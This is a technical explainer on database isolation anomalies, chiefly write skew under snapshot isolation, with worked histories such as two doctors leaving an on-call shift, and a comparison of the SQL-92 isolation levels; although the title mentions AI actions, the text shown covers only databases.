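# Write skew and other isolation anomalies in databases, and their counterpart in AI actions approved one at a time

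## Transactions, invariants and the guarantee of serial execution

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database system treats as one unit, so either all of its changes take effect or none do. Busy systems run many transactions at once, and the steps of one fall between the steps of another. An isolation anomaly is a wrong result caused by this interleaving alone, with no bug in any single program and no hardware failure. In write skew, which is one such anomaly, two transactions read the same data, each changes a different part of it, and together they break a rule that either would have kept if run alone.

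Serial execution, in which transactions run one at a time, rules out every such anomaly. If each program preserves an invariant when run alone, any interleaving of the programs also preserves it, provided the interleaving has the same effect as a serial run. The proof is short, but it rests on several assumptions, each of which real systems can violate.

### Transactions and histories

*The Problem*, the opening chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's (1987) textbook on concurrency control, describes a database as a set of named items, each with a value. The values at one moment make up the database's state. A transaction is one execution of a program that reads and writes these items, and it ends by either committing or aborting. If it commits, the system guarantees that its changes are permanent, even if there are later failures. If it aborts, the system undoes all its effects.

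A bank transfer is one example of a transaction. The program reads the balance of the paying account and aborts if it is too low. Otherwise it lowers that balance, raises the other one and commits. The system can also abort the transfer, for instance when a crash interrupts it after the debit and before the credit. A cash machine should therefore not dispense cash until the withdrawal has committed, because the system can still undo it before then.

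A history is a record of the order in which the operations of several transactions took place. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, use a shorthand that most of the literature shares. In it r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads item x, w1[x] that it writes x, c1 that it commits and a1 that it aborts. A read can also cover every record that meets some condition P, and then the notation is r1[P]. The transfer from account x to account y becomes

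    r1[x] w1[x] r1[y] w1[y] c1

The shorthand leaves out the values and what the program computed between operations. *Serializability Theory*, the second chapter of the 1987 textbook, therefore cautiously assumes that any value a transaction writes may depend on everything it has read so far. Results about a history then hold for every program that could have produced it.

### Invariants and correct transactions

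An invariant is a condition on the whole database state that must hold whenever no transaction is in progress. The idea of organising concurrency around such conditions goes back to *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976). They observed that a system cannot enforce its rules at every write. During a transfer between accounts, for example, the total is briefly wrong because one account has lost the money and the other has not yet gained it. They therefore grouped actions into transactions, which they called "units of consistency", and assumed that each transaction, run alone, takes one consistent state to another. Garcia Molina (1999) later recalled that the paper's formal model made him take the field more seriously, and that his thesis basically started from it.

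Program verification has a compact way to write their assumption. For an invariant I and a transaction T, the claim

    {I} T {I}

reads "if I holds before T runs alone, I holds after". A transaction for which the claim is true is a correct transaction. I may fail in the middle of T, as it does in the transfer. An aborted transaction satisfies the claim trivially, since it leaves the state as it found it.

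A hospital roster makes a good running example. Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, introduced a version of it with a table of doctors, shifts and statuses:

| Doctor | Shift | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Monday night | on call |
| Bob | Monday night | on call |
| Alice | Tuesday night | reserve |
| Carol | Tuesday night | on call |

The invariant is that every shift has at least one doctor on call. A doctor d who wants to leave shift s runs this transaction, in the form that Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, gave it:

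    n := number of doctors on call for shift s
    if n >= 2: set the status of d for shift s to "reserve", then commit
    otherwise: abort

To show that the transaction is correct, suppose that it runs alone and that every shift starts with someone on call. If n is less than 2 (the invariant excludes 0, so n must be 1), the transaction aborts and changes nothing. If n is at least 2, it changes one doctor's status and touches no other shift, so at least n − 1 doctors, and therefore at least one, remain on call. The invariant holds at the end in both cases.

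The argument depends on an unstated premise, that each doctor has only one row per shift. If Alice appeared twice on Monday night and the program counted rows, it could count two, take Alice off and leave nobody on the shift. Cahill and colleagues avoid this by counting distinct doctors. Their program also works in the opposite order. It first moves the doctor to reserve, then counts who is left, and rolls back if the count is zero. The program is still correct, even though it may briefly break the rule within the transaction.

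Run two of these transactions one after the other, the first for Alice and the second for Bob, and write x and y for their Monday rows. The history is

    r1[x] r1[y] w1[x] c1 r2[x] r2[y] a2

Alice gets the night off. Bob's transaction counts one doctor, himself, and aborts.

### From serial runs to serializable ones

A history is serial if each transaction finishes before the next one starts. Suppose correct transactions T1, T2, …, Tn run serially from an initial state D0, and each Tk takes the database from state D(k−1) to state Dk. If I holds in D(k−1), it also holds in Dk, because Tk runs alone from D(k−1) and {I} Tk {I} is true. By induction, if I holds in D0, it holds in every state from D0 to Dn.

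This argument doesn't depend on which transaction goes first, so it covers all n! serial orders. That is useful because real systems rarely run serially. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a system with no interleaving may use its resources poorly. They also accept executions that are serializable, meaning that they have the same effect as some serial execution of the same transactions. The *Transaction Isolation* chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, reports essentially the same definition from the SQL standard.

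The proof extends to any serializable history that starts from D0. The history's committed transactions leave the database in the state that some serial run of them from D0 would have left. The invariant holds at the end of every such run, so it also holds at the end of the history.

Eswaran and colleagues have an example that shows where the line falls. The rule is a = b. Transaction 1 adds 100 to a and then to b, and transaction 2 doubles a and then b. Start both items at 100. If transaction 1 goes first, both end at 400, and if transaction 2 goes first, both end at 300. The results differ and the rule survives either way; serializability promises *some* serial outcome and leaves open which. Now interleave them:

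    r1[a] w1[a] r2[a] w2[a] r1[b] w1[b] r2[b] w2[b] c1 c2

Both items end at 400, as if transaction 1 had run first. Swap the order in which the transactions handle b, and the history becomes

    r1[a] w1[a] r2[a] w2[a] r2[b] w2[b] r1[b] w1[b] c1 c2

This time a ends at 400 and b at 300. No serial order gives that result, and the rule is broken.

Two operations conflict if they come from different transactions, touch the same item and include at least one write. Only the order of conflicting operations can affect the outcome, so comparing that order is enough to tell the two histories apart without computing any values. Transaction 1 comes first on both items in the harmless history, but in the harmful one it comes first on a and second on b, and no serial order can match both. *Serializability Theory* uses this comparison as its working definition, calling a history serializable if some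 serial history of its committed transactions puts every conflicting pair in the same order. This test is a little stricter than requiring the same effect, so it rejects some histories that would do no damage. The textbook uses it anyway because an efficient scheduler that allowed exactly the wider class the chapter considers could exist only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

The same chapter also proves that the transactions committed by any given point in a serializable history form a serializable history themselves. So if the system crashes and recovery restores exactly the committed work, the restored state satisfies the invariant.

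Serializability lets programmers prove n programs correct with n separate proofs. Without it, Ports and Grittner observe, someone must analyse each transaction against all the others it might run alongside, which takes on the order of n² comparisons. They judged that analysis "simply not feasible" for one of the systems behind their work, at the Wisconsin courts, which had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries. According to the PostgreSQL Wiki's *SSI* page, a transaction that does the right thing alone will either do so in any mix of serializable transactions or be rolled back with an error. The drawback is that after a rollback, the program must discard whatever the failed attempt read and start again from the beginning.

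### What the proof assumes

Every transaction must preserve the particular invariant in question. Bernstein and colleagues imagine a bank that adds a database item holding the sum of all balances. The transfer program preserves the new invariant because it moves money without changing the total. The deposit program, which was correct before, violates the invariant each time it runs because it doesn't update the new item. In the hospital example, one maintenance script that sets statuses without counting who is on call can leave a shift empty, even if all transactions run serially.

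A correct transaction must also preserve the invariant from *any* state that satisfies it, so the check has to happen inside the transaction. Suppose a web page shows two doctors on call, Bob clicks "leave shift", and the resulting transaction changes his status without counting again. If Bob is the only doctor on call when the transaction runs, the invariant holds beforehand but nobody is on call afterward. The claim {I} T {I} is therefore false for this transaction, even if Bob's click was reasonable given what the page showed.

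The induction requires a starting state in which I holds, because a correct transaction does not have to restore I if it is already broken. For example, if someone imports a roster with an unstaffed shift, the on-call transaction will count zero and abort, and the shift will stay unstaffed.

For write skew, the most important assumption is that all of a transaction's reads and writes take effect at one point in the order. Serializable execution provides this. Databases also offer weaker isolation levels, which give up part of this guarantee for speed. At such a level, if both doctors' transactions count the doctors on call before either one writes, both go ahead and Monday night has no doctor. Running only the important transactions at the strongest level does not fully solve the problem because, as Berenson and colleagues warn, transactions at weaker levels may produce invalid data that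 the important ones then read. Also, if a transaction reads a value written by another and commits before the other aborts, it has acted on a write that the database treats as never made. Bernstein and colleagues treat preventing this as a separate requirement, recoverability.

Finally, nothing may change the data outside a transaction, and transactions may influence one another only through the database. The second condition is hard to keep when people are involved. In one of the textbook's examples, a user reads the output of a transaction that has not yet committed and types something based on it into another transaction. If the first transaction then aborts, the second should abort too, but the database has no record that the user carried information between them. Similarly, a user who needs two transactions to take effect in a particular order should wait for the first to commit before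 submitting the second. Even this can fail under some methods of concurrency control. If the two transactions share no data and others run alongside them, the only equivalent serial order may put the second one first.

### Rules that a database can enforce itself

The proof refers to I at every step, but the database system usually contains no statement of I. Eswaran and colleagues remarked that people never write down most such assertions, and that a complete set for a real system would be about as large as the system itself. The scheduler, which decides the order of operations, works from the operations that transactions submit, without access to the program text or the purpose of the count. Serializability is valuable because, as Cahill and colleagues stress, it maintains integrity constraints even when nobody has declared them to the database.

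Some rules can be declared to the database system, which then rejects any change that would violate them. A row check is a condition on the values within one row, such as a price that must be positive. A unique key forbids two rows from having the same values in chosen columns, so a product table can be limited to one row per product number. Both examples come from PostgreSQL's *Constraints* chapter. A foreign key requires that a value in one row match an existing row, usually in another table. PostgreSQL also has exclusion constraints, which generalise the unique key and can forbid, for example, overlapping bookings of a room. According to Ports and Grittner, the system can enforce rules declared in these ways at any isolation level.

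In the roster, a row check can limit the status to "on call" or "reserve". A unique key on doctor and shift can guarantee the hidden premise that there are no duplicate rows, and a foreign key can ensure that every doctor listed is on the staff. None of these constraints sets a minimum number of rows of a given kind, so none can express the on-call rule for the table as it stands. A designer could enforce the rule by adding a table that records one responsible doctor for each shift, with a foreign key to that doctor's on-call row. But every program that takes a doctor off call would then have to check the new table and record a replacement where necessary.

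Putting the count into a row check instead would require the check to look at other rows, which PostgreSQL's manual warns against. Such a check may appear to work in simple tests, but later changes to those other rows can make the condition false. It can also stop a valid backup from loading, because the rows may arrive in an order that fails the check before all of them are loaded.

SQL does have a construct for arbitrary rules, the assertion. In a 2014 mailing-list reply, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane explained that PostgreSQL, like other databases, did not implement assertions because enforcing them was "nigh prohibitive". A rule like the hospital's therefore depends on correct programs and on the order in which the system lets them run. In 2012 Ports and Grittner noted that PostgreSQL, like many other databases, used its weakest isolation level by default.

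## Write skew under snapshot isolation, step by step

Snapshot isolation is a popular weaker alternative to serializability. Each transaction reads from a fixed snapshot of the database, taken when the transaction starts. The system aborts a transaction only if it changed an item to which a concurrent transaction has already committed a change. Berenson and colleagues defined the level in 1995, and *Analysing Snapshot Isolation* (Cerone and Gotsman, 2018) reports that most major databases implement it. Some offer no stronger level. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on Amazon's distributed database of that name, says snapshot isolation is the only level the system currently supports. The paper also says the main practical drawback is that write skew limits the business rules that transactions can enforce.

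The hospital's on-call rule can fail under snapshot isolation even if every program that touches the roster is correct.

### The algorithm

A system using snapshot isolation keeps several versions of each item, so an old value stays readable after a transaction replaces it. Each transaction T goes through five steps.

1. T receives a start timestamp, which can be any time before its first read.
2. When T reads an item, it gets the last version committed before its start timestamp. Later commits stay invisible to T, however long it runs.
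3. When T writes an item, the new value goes into a private store. T's own later reads return that value, but no other transaction can read it yet.
4. When T is ready to commit, it receives a commit timestamp larger than any timestamp issued so far.
5. The system compares T's write set (the items T wrote) with the write set of each transaction that committed between T's start and commit timestamps. If any of them shares an item with T, T aborts. Otherwise T commits, and its versions become visible to transactions that start later.

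The test in step 5, called first-committer-wins, prevents two concurrent transactions from both committing a change to the same item. Transactions are concurrent if the intervals from their start to their end overlap. Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues (2005), in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable*, point out that the test resembles older validation schemes, except that it checks only the items a transaction wrote, not those it read. That omission makes write skew possible.

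Real systems often run the test earlier. Fekete and colleagues describe Oracle's version, which they call first-updater-wins. A transaction locks a row when it updates it. A concurrent transaction that tries to update the same row has to wait, and it aborts if the first one commits. If the first has already committed, the second aborts at once. This variant also checks only writes, so the examples below have the same outcome under either variant. The timestamps aren't essential either, since *On the Semantics of Snapshot Isolation* (Raad, Lahav and Vafeiadis, 2019) gives two equivalent definitions that use locks instead.

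Snapshot isolation is attractive because reads and writes never wait for each other. A transaction also never reads another's changes half-applied, such as a transfer that has left one account but not reached the other. Weaker isolation levels allow a form of this called read skew.

### Two doctors leave at once

Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call for Monday night, and both ask to leave at about the same time. As before, x is Alice's row and y is Bob's. Transaction 1 runs for Alice and transaction 2 for Bob. Both use the program that counts the doctors on call and goes ahead if there are at least two.

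| Time | Transaction 1 (Alice) | Transaction 2 (Bob) | On call in the committed database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts; snapshot has Alice and Bob on call | | Alice, Bob |
| 2 | | starts; snapshot has Alice and Bob on call | Alice, Bob |
| 3 | counts 2 | | Alice, Bob |
| 4 | | counts 2 | Alice, Bob |
| 5 | sets x to "reserve" privately | | Alice, Bob |
| 6 | | sets y to "reserve" privately | Alice, Bob |
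| 7 | write set {x}; passes the test and commits | | Bob |
| 8 | | write set {y}; passes the test and commits | nobody |

The system applies its test correctly both times. At time 7 no other transaction has committed since time 1, so there is nothing to compare. At time 8 the system finds that transaction 1 committed after transaction 2 started, so it compares {x} with {y}. The two sets have no item in common, and transaction 2 commits as well. The history is

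    r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y] c1 c2

No serial order produces this result, because the second transaction would abort.

Counting again just before committing doesn't prevent write skew. If transaction 2 counts again after time 7, the count includes its own private change to Bob's row but still uses Alice's row from the snapshot from time 2. The result is one doctor, Alice, which seems to satisfy the rule, although the committed database already has her on reserve. Cahill and colleagues' program, which changes the doctor's status before counting, fails for the same reason. Transaction 1 counts Bob and transaction 2 counts Alice, so neither count is zero and neither transaction rolls back.

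The failure can happen only if the two transactions overlap in time. If transaction 2 starts after time 7, its snapshot has Alice on reserve, so it counts one doctor and aborts. Short transactions are less likely to overlap, which makes the failure less likely, but any overlap leaves it possible.

### The same failure with numbers

The example in the 1995 paper is a history called H5, on two items whose sum must stay positive. Berenson and colleagues had in mind a bank that lets one of several jointly held accounts go negative as long as the combined balance does not. Accounts x and y each hold 50. Transaction 1 sets y to −40 and transaction 2 sets x to −40:

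    r1[x=50] r1[y=50] r2[x=50] r2[y=50] w1[y=-40] w2[x=-40] c1 c2

The number after each equals sign is the value read or written. Transaction 1 has read 50 in x and writes −40 to y, so it computes the new sum as 50 − 40 = 10, which is allowed. Transaction 2 has read 50 in y and writes −40 to x, so it computes the same sum. Their write sets, {y} and {x}, do not overlap, so both commit, and the combined balance is then −80. In a serial run, the second transaction would read 50 and −40, compute that its change would bring the sum to −80, and would not make the change.

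Each transaction in H5 withdraws 90 from a combined balance of 100. More generally, if the combined balance is S and the withdrawals are a and b, one transaction checks that a < S and the other checks that b < S. The rule requires a + b < S, which can be false even when both checks pass. If k concurrent transactions withdraw from k different accounts with combined balance S, each compares only its own withdrawal with S, so the total withdrawn can come close to kS.

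In an example from Fekete and colleagues, two accounts hold 70 and 80, and a withdrawal of 100 from each leaves −30 and −20. They explain that the anomaly is called "write skew" because the transactions update two different items, each on the assumption that the other item does not change. They also observed this kind of history on an Oracle database with its isolation level set to "serializable", Oracle's name for its form of snapshot isolation.

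The rule can also be an upper limit. Jepsen's *A5B (Write Skew)*, a reference page from a project that tests distributed databases, describes two electricians working on one panel. The panel can carry 200 amps and already has 160 in use. Each electrician reads all the circuits, finds 40 amps free and adds a 30-amp circuit, using a different slot from the other electrician. The two new circuits bring the total to 220 amps.

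### Where the serial proof breaks

The proof for serial runs repeats one step: if the invariant I holds before a correct transaction T, it holds after T. To see where this step fails for Bob's transaction, let D be the state in its snapshot, with both doctors on call, and let W be its change, which moves Bob to reserve. Let D′ be the committed state just before W takes effect, when Alice is already on reserve. Let D + W be the result of applying W to D.

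The invariant I holds in D, and the count of two is correct for D. Applying W to D leaves Alice on call, so I also holds in D + W. The correctness claim {I} T {I} covers only this case. But the database moves to D′ + W, and no one has proved that I holds there.

In a serial run, no other transaction commits between T's reads and its writes, so D′ is the same as D. Under snapshot isolation, Berenson and colleagues write, "a transaction's Reads come at one instant and the Writes at another". Bob's check was true of the snapshot, but by the time his change reached the database, the number of doctors on call had fallen to one and the check no longer held.

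Both transactions read only consistent data. D satisfies the invariant, and so does D′, in which Bob is still on call. The private results the two transactions computed, one with only Alice on call and one with only Bob, also satisfy it. The first state to violate the invariant is D′ + W, which neither transaction read or checked. A monitor that looked for transactions reading inconsistent states would therefore find nothing until D′ + W had been committed.

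The first-committer-wins rule guarantees that D and D′ agree on every item T wrote, because otherwise T would have aborted. If T also wrote every item its check depended on, the check would still be true in D′ and the proof would hold. But Bob's check depended on Alice's row, which his transaction only read.

Some proof methods deal with the gap directly. *Alone Together* (2017) presents a "rely-guarantee" proof system for weakly isolated transactions, where each program's proof states which changes others can make while it runs without breaking it. The on-call program is still correct if another doctor joins the shift after the count, since that only raises the number, but it can fail if a doctor leaves.

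### Rows that do not exist yet

In the examples so far, each transaction reads a row that the other changes. Write skew can also occur when neither changes any existing row. Berenson and colleagues consider a set of job tasks whose hours must not add up to more than 8. The tasks in the set currently total 7 hours. Two transactions each add up the hours, find room for one more, and insert a new one-hour task. With P for the condition that picks out the tasks in the set, and a and b for the new rows, the history is

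    r1[P] r2[P] w1[insert a to P] w2[insert b to P] c1 c2

Each transaction computes 7 + 1 = 8, which is within the cap. The write sets, {a} and {b}, contain different new rows, and any new index entries also differ. Because the write sets don't overlap, first-committer-wins allows both transactions to commit, and the set now holds 9 hours of work. If the transactions ran serially, the second would read 8 hours and stop.

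The proof fails at the same point as before. The total is 7 hours in the snapshot D and 8 hours in the later state D′. This time, every row that transaction 2 read has the same value in both states, but one more row satisfies the condition in D′. A system that compared only the rows a transaction had read would miss the change. To find it, the system would have to evaluate the condition again. The transaction can't detect the change by repeating its query, because the query returns the same set of rows from the snapshot, plus any the transaction has added.

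Fekete and colleagues describe a version in which the conflicting rows don't exist yet. An employee may be assigned at most eight hours of work per day. Two transactions check the same day, find no assignments, and each insert a five-hour one, for a total of ten hours. Fekete and colleagues call this predicate-based write skew and treat it as a different kind of anomaly from the bank example, because locking existing rows cannot prevent it.

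### Testing the definition

Write skew occurs when two concurrent transactions each read what the other overwrites, write different items and both commit. For the predicate form, "what the other overwrites" has to include the set of rows that satisfy a condition. The original definition is less tidy. As Jepsen notes, the 1995 paper describes both transactions as reading both x and y, but the history it gives has each reading only one:

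    r1[x] ... r2[y] ... w1[y] ... w2[x] ... (c1 and c2 occur)

The shorter history is the better definition because it contains only the reads that matter. Even with only those reads, the two transactions can break a rule. Suppose x and y are integers whose sum must stay positive. One transaction reads x and sets y to 1 − x, while the other reads y and sets x to 1 − y. Each writes the lowest value that keeps the sum positive, and neither needs to read the item it overwrites. Either transaction run alone leaves a sum of 1. If they run concurrently from x = y = 50, each writes −49 and the sum is −98. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) uses the same short history to argue that avoiding write-write conflicts is not sufficient for serializability.

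Snapshot isolation prevents lost updates, a different anomaly from write skew in which two transactions update the same row and one change overwrites the other. In an example from Fekete and colleagues, x is 50, and one transaction is meant to add 10 and another 20. Both read 50. The second writes 70 and commits. The first then tries to write 60, but it aborts because both write sets contain x. It can then restart, read 70 and write 80. At some weaker isolation levels, both would commit and the 20 would be lost.

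If every rule concerns only the values within a single row, correct transactions cannot break any of the rules under snapshot isolation. Each row in the committed database is a version written as a whole by one transaction. That transaction started from a valid snapshot and, being correct, left every row valid in its own view. Combining the changes of several transactions can bring together rows from different writers, but it cannot mix two writers' values within a row.

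The argument assumes that the system versions whole rows and checks for conflicts between them. Fekete and colleagues' theory works for units of any size, down to a single field. If a database checked each field separately, and x and y were two columns of one row, H5 could happen inside that row. Ports and Grittner write that PostgreSQL, like most databases with snapshot isolation, locks whole rows for writing.

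The word "every" also matters. If write skew has already made the sum of x and y negative, a third transaction might copy that sum into another row, where it must be positive. The third transaction is correct, since it would write a positive number if the sum were valid, but it now writes a negative one. A declared check on that row would block the write, but the sum of x and y would still be wrong.

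If a third doctor is on duty on Monday night when Alice and Bob both leave, each transaction counts three doctors and both commit, leaving one doctor on call. This is still write skew because the two transactions have the same pattern of reads and writes as before. The final roster is the same as a serial run would have produced. However, the history fails the stricter test for serializability, which compares the order of conflicting operations, because each transaction read the other's row before the other changed it.

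**Two copies that make a swap.** The third-doctor case might suggest that write skew is harmless whenever the outcome looks serial, and harmful otherwise. An example from Jaffray (2022), in *What write skew looks like*, shows that the second half is wrong. One transaction copies x to y, and the other copies y to x. Starting from x = 3 and y = 5, a serial run ends with both items at 3 or both at 5, depending on which transaction goes first. Snapshot isolation also allows

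    r1[x=3] r2[y=5] w1[y=3] w2[x=5] c1 c2

which leaves x = 5 and y = 3. The values have changed places, and no serial order can do that. The history is therefore not serializable even by the looser standard that compares only final states. Yet a rule such as "x and y are both positive" survives, because the transactions only move existing values around.

*Guard Independence and Constraint-Preserving Snapshot Isolation* (Hegner, 2014) extends the swap to a ring of n items, where each of n transactions copies the next item's value into its own item. When the transactions run concurrently, they rotate all the values by one place. No serial order gives that result, because whichever transaction goes first overwrites a value that another still has to copy. Removing any one transaction makes the rest serializable. The rotation violates no constraint, because the example doesn't define one.

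Hegner sets this beside n bank accounts whose average must stay above 100, with each transaction taking 1 from a different account. If the total is 100n + 2, any single withdrawal is fine, but two concurrent ones bring the average down to exactly 100 and break the rule. (Hegner's own starting total is 100n + 1, which is a slip, since even one withdrawal would then break it.)

So a history can fail to be serializable without breaking an invariant. Serializability guarantees that correct transactions preserve the invariant from a valid starting state. Without serializability, the outcome depends on the invariant as well as the history. Suppose the invariant in the swap example is instead that x must not exceed y. Both copying transactions are correct, because either one, run alone, leaves x equal to y. But the swap changes x from 3 to 5 and y from 5 to 3, which breaks the invariant. The programs,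 starting values and history are the same as in the harmless case, so a database that tracks only reads and writes cannot tell the two cases apart.

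## Invariants broken at weaker isolation levels

Snapshot isolation allows write skew, but it prevents several other anomalies that can break an invariant at weaker levels. It is not among the four levels in the 1992 SQL standard (SQL-92), which from weakest to strongest are read uncommitted, read committed, repeatable read and serializable. Most of the histories below come from Berenson and colleagues, who examined the standard's definitions in 1995. Every transaction in these histories is correct when it runs alone.

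### Unfinished work

A dirty write occurs when one transaction overwrites a value that another has written but not yet committed. Suppose the rule is x = y. Transaction 1 sets both items to 1, and transaction 2 sets both to 2:

    w1[x=1] w2[x=2] w2[y=2] c2 w1[y=1] c1

Transaction 2 wrote x last and transaction 1 wrote y last, so the history ends with x = 2 and y = 1. Neither transaction read anything, so neither could detect the other's writes.

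Dirty writes also make it hard to undo an aborted transaction. In the history w1[x] w2[x] a1, restoring the value x had before transaction 1 started would also erase transaction 2's change. If the system leaves x alone and transaction 2 then aborts too, restoring the value from before transaction 2's write would bring back transaction 1's aborted change. For this reason, even the weakest locking systems make a transaction hold its write locks until it ends, which forces other transactions to wait before writing the same items.

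A dirty read occurs when a transaction reads a value that another has not yet committed. Accounts x and y each hold 50, and transaction 1 moves 40 from x to y. Transaction 2 adds up the balances when the transfer is half done:

    r1[x=50] w1[x=10] r2[y=50] r2[x=10] c2 r1[y=50] w1[y=90] c1

Transaction 2 computes a total of 60 instead of 100. The accounts end up correct, at 10 and 90, so if transaction 2 only prints the total, the harm is one wrong report. But if it stores the total in a third item z, which must always equal x + y, then z ends at 60 while x + y is 100, and the committed database violates the invariant.

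Under snapshot isolation, the same operations can happen in the same order without harm, because Transaction 2 reads the last committed values, 50 and 50, and gets a total of 100.

### Committed data and wrong results

Read committed prevents both dirty writes and dirty reads, but it allows lost updates. In the next history x starts at 100, transaction 1 adds 30 and transaction 2 adds 20:

    r1[x=100] r2[x=100] w2[x=120] c2 w1[x=130] c1

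The balance ends at 130 instead of 150. A balance of 130 is valid on its own, so the broken rule usually connects the balance to other data. For example, each deposit might also add a row to a ledger, with the balance required to equal the opening 100 plus all the deposits in the ledger. The ledger now shows deposits of 50, but the balance has risen by only 30. Snapshot isolation would abort transaction 1, because transaction 2 committed a change to x after transaction 1 started.

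Whether an update is lost depends on how the program is written. At read committed in PostgreSQL, a command that adds 20 to the row's value waits for a concurrent update to commit and then adds to the new value. The concurrent update is lost only if the program reads 100, computes 120 itself and writes that number. In an example from *Data Concurrency and Consistency*, a chapter of Oracle's 19c database manual, two sessions change the salary of an employee called Banda. One sets it to 7000. The other, which read the old salary of 6200, waits for the first to commit and then overwrites the 7000 with 6300. The chapter leaves it to application developers to handle such cases.

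Read skew occurs when a transaction reads one item before another transaction's changes and a related item after them. This time transaction 2 makes the transfer of 40, and transaction 1 adds up the balances:

    r1[x=50] r2[x=50] w2[x=10] r2[y=50] w2[y=90] c2 r1[y=90] c1

The total is 140. Transaction 1 read only committed values, but the database never held 50 in x and 90 in y at the same time. Suppose the invariant is that the combined balance must not go below zero, and transaction 1 withdraws 120 from y only if the total covers it. The total of 140 passes this check, so the transaction sets y to −30. With 10 left in x, the combined balance is −20. A snapshot would have shown 50 in each, and the check would have failed.

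A nonrepeatable read, or fuzzy read, occurs when a transaction reads the same item twice and gets different values. Berenson and colleagues treat it as a special case of read skew in which the two related items are the same one.

Phantoms involve rows that start or stop matching a search condition. Suppose a company has ten active employees and also stores their number in an item z. Transaction 1 lists the employees and then checks the list against z. In between, transaction 2 hires someone. With P for the condition "is an active employee", the history is

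    r1[P] w2[insert y to P] r2[z=10] w2[z=11] c2 r1[z=11] c1

Transaction 1 has ten names but a count of eleven. Locking the ten rows it had read would not have helped, because the new row was not among them. Snapshot isolation prevents this discrepancy by returning the old count of ten, but phantoms can still cause harm under it, as in the example of the eight-hour cap on job tasks.

At read committed, even a single command can produce a result that no serial order would. The PostgreSQL manual gives the example of a table with two rows, whose hit counts are 9 and 10. One transaction adds 1 to both counts. Before it commits, another session tries to delete every row with a count of 10. The delete command skips the first row, which still has 9 in the last committed version, and waits for the second. Once the first transaction commits, the second row has 11 and no longer matches. The command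 deletes nothing, although a row with a count of 10 existed before the update and another exists after it. In either serial order, it would have deleted one row.

### Invalid reads and outdated reads

The correctness claim {I} T {I} applies only to runs of T that start with I true. In a dirty read or a read skew, T may read values that together violate I, such as balances that add up to 60 or 140 when the total is always 100. The proof of T doesn't cover what T does with such values. In the read skew, transaction 1 read values that violated I even though both committed states of the database were valid.

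In a lost update, by contrast, Transaction 1 read a valid state and computed the right result for it, but the state had changed by the time it wrote. Write skew fails the same way. In *What Fekete’s Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation*, Brooker, an engineer who works on Amazon's databases, traces write skew to the gap between the state a transaction reads and the state its changes apply to. First-committer-wins does not catch write skew because the transaction only read the outdated item.

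A program that knows the total must be 100 can stop when it reads 140. Alice's and Bob's transactions both read a valid roster, so a similar check would not have helped them.

Dirty writes fit neither description, because the transactions in the x = y example read nothing. The proof fails in that example because transaction 2's writes took effect between transaction 1's two writes.

### Why the SQL-92 definitions were ambiguous

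The SQL standard defined its isolation levels mainly by which of three "phenomena" they allow: dirty reads, nonrepeatable reads and phantoms. Read uncommitted allows all three. Read committed forbids dirty reads, repeatable read also forbids nonrepeatable reads, and serializable forbids all three.

The trouble lay in the English wording. The standard describes a dirty read as one transaction reading what another has written but not committed, and adds that if the writer then rolls back, the reader has used a value that never really existed. It is unclear whether the rollback is part of the definition or just an example of the harm. Berenson and colleagues wrote out both readings:

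    strict:  w1[x] ... r2[x] ... (a1 and c2, in either order)
    broad:   w1[x] ... r2[x] ... (c1 or a1)

The strict reading forbids only histories in which the harm has occurred, while the broad one forbids any history that might lead to it. In the transfer with the total of 60, transaction 1 commits, so the history contains no dirty read in the strict sense. It also repeats no read or query, so the strict reading would allow it even at the strongest isolation level. The same problem arises with the other two phenomena. The history with the total of 140 contains no nonrepeatable read in the strict sense because transaction 1 never reads x a second time, and the employee history contains no strict phantom because no query runs twice. Since all three histories are plainly wrong, Berenson and colleagues concluded that the broad readings must be the intended ones.

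The SQL standard's three phenomena don't cover dirty writes, so "A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels" (1995) proposed forbidding them at every level. The standard's definition of a phantom mentions only new rows, although an update or a delete can also change which rows match a condition.

A separate clause in the standard does require the serializable level to provide what is "commonly known as fully serializable execution". But the table of phenomena is more prominent, and Berenson and colleagues reported a common misconception that excluding its three phenomena is enough. Snapshot isolation is a counterexample under the strict readings of the phenomena, because it has no dirty reads and a repeated read or query always gives the same answer apart from the transaction's own changes, yet it allows write skew. The manual for OceanBase, a distributed database with an Oracle-compatible mode,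 still describes the standard's serializable level as only needing to avoid the listed anomalies. PostgreSQL's manual avoids the problem by adding a fourth phenomenon, the "serialization anomaly", which is any result that no serial order could produce.

The broad readings are limited too, because they restate locking rules. Forbidding the broad dirty read, for instance, amounts to making every reader take a lock. This works for systems that keep one version of each item, but in a system with several versions, the order of operations alone does not show which value a transaction read. The transfer history contains w1[x] followed by r2[x], which matches the broad dirty read, but under snapshot isolation that read harmlessly returns the old value. Berenson and colleagues therefore translated snapshot histories into equivalent single-version ones before comparing levels.

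Definitions that list forbidden anomalies are still easy to get wrong. *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde* (2026) examined such a definition for "read atomic", a level at which a transaction sees either all of another's writes or none. The definition listed twelve anomalies, and a history was conjectured to satisfy read atomic exactly when it had none of them. Isolde, a tool that generates histories to compare definitions, produced a history that has none of the twelve anomalies but violates read atomic. This counterexample needs only one item, while all the listed anomalies about the order of transactions need at least two.

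### The levels compared

In the locking version of the standard's levels, the difference lies in how long a transaction keeps its read locks. At read committed it releases them almost at once. At repeatable read it keeps the locks on rows until it ends, but soon releases the lock on the search condition, so other transactions can add matching rows. At serializable it keeps both. With the snapshot row corrected, the 1995 paper's comparison is as follows:

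| Level | Dirty write | Dirty read | Lost update | Fuzzy read | Phantom | Read skew | Write skew on existing rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read committed | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cursor stability | no | no | sometimes | sometimes | yes | yes | sometimes |
| Repeatable read (locking) | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
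| Snapshot isolation | no | no | no | broad sense only | broad sense only | no | yes |
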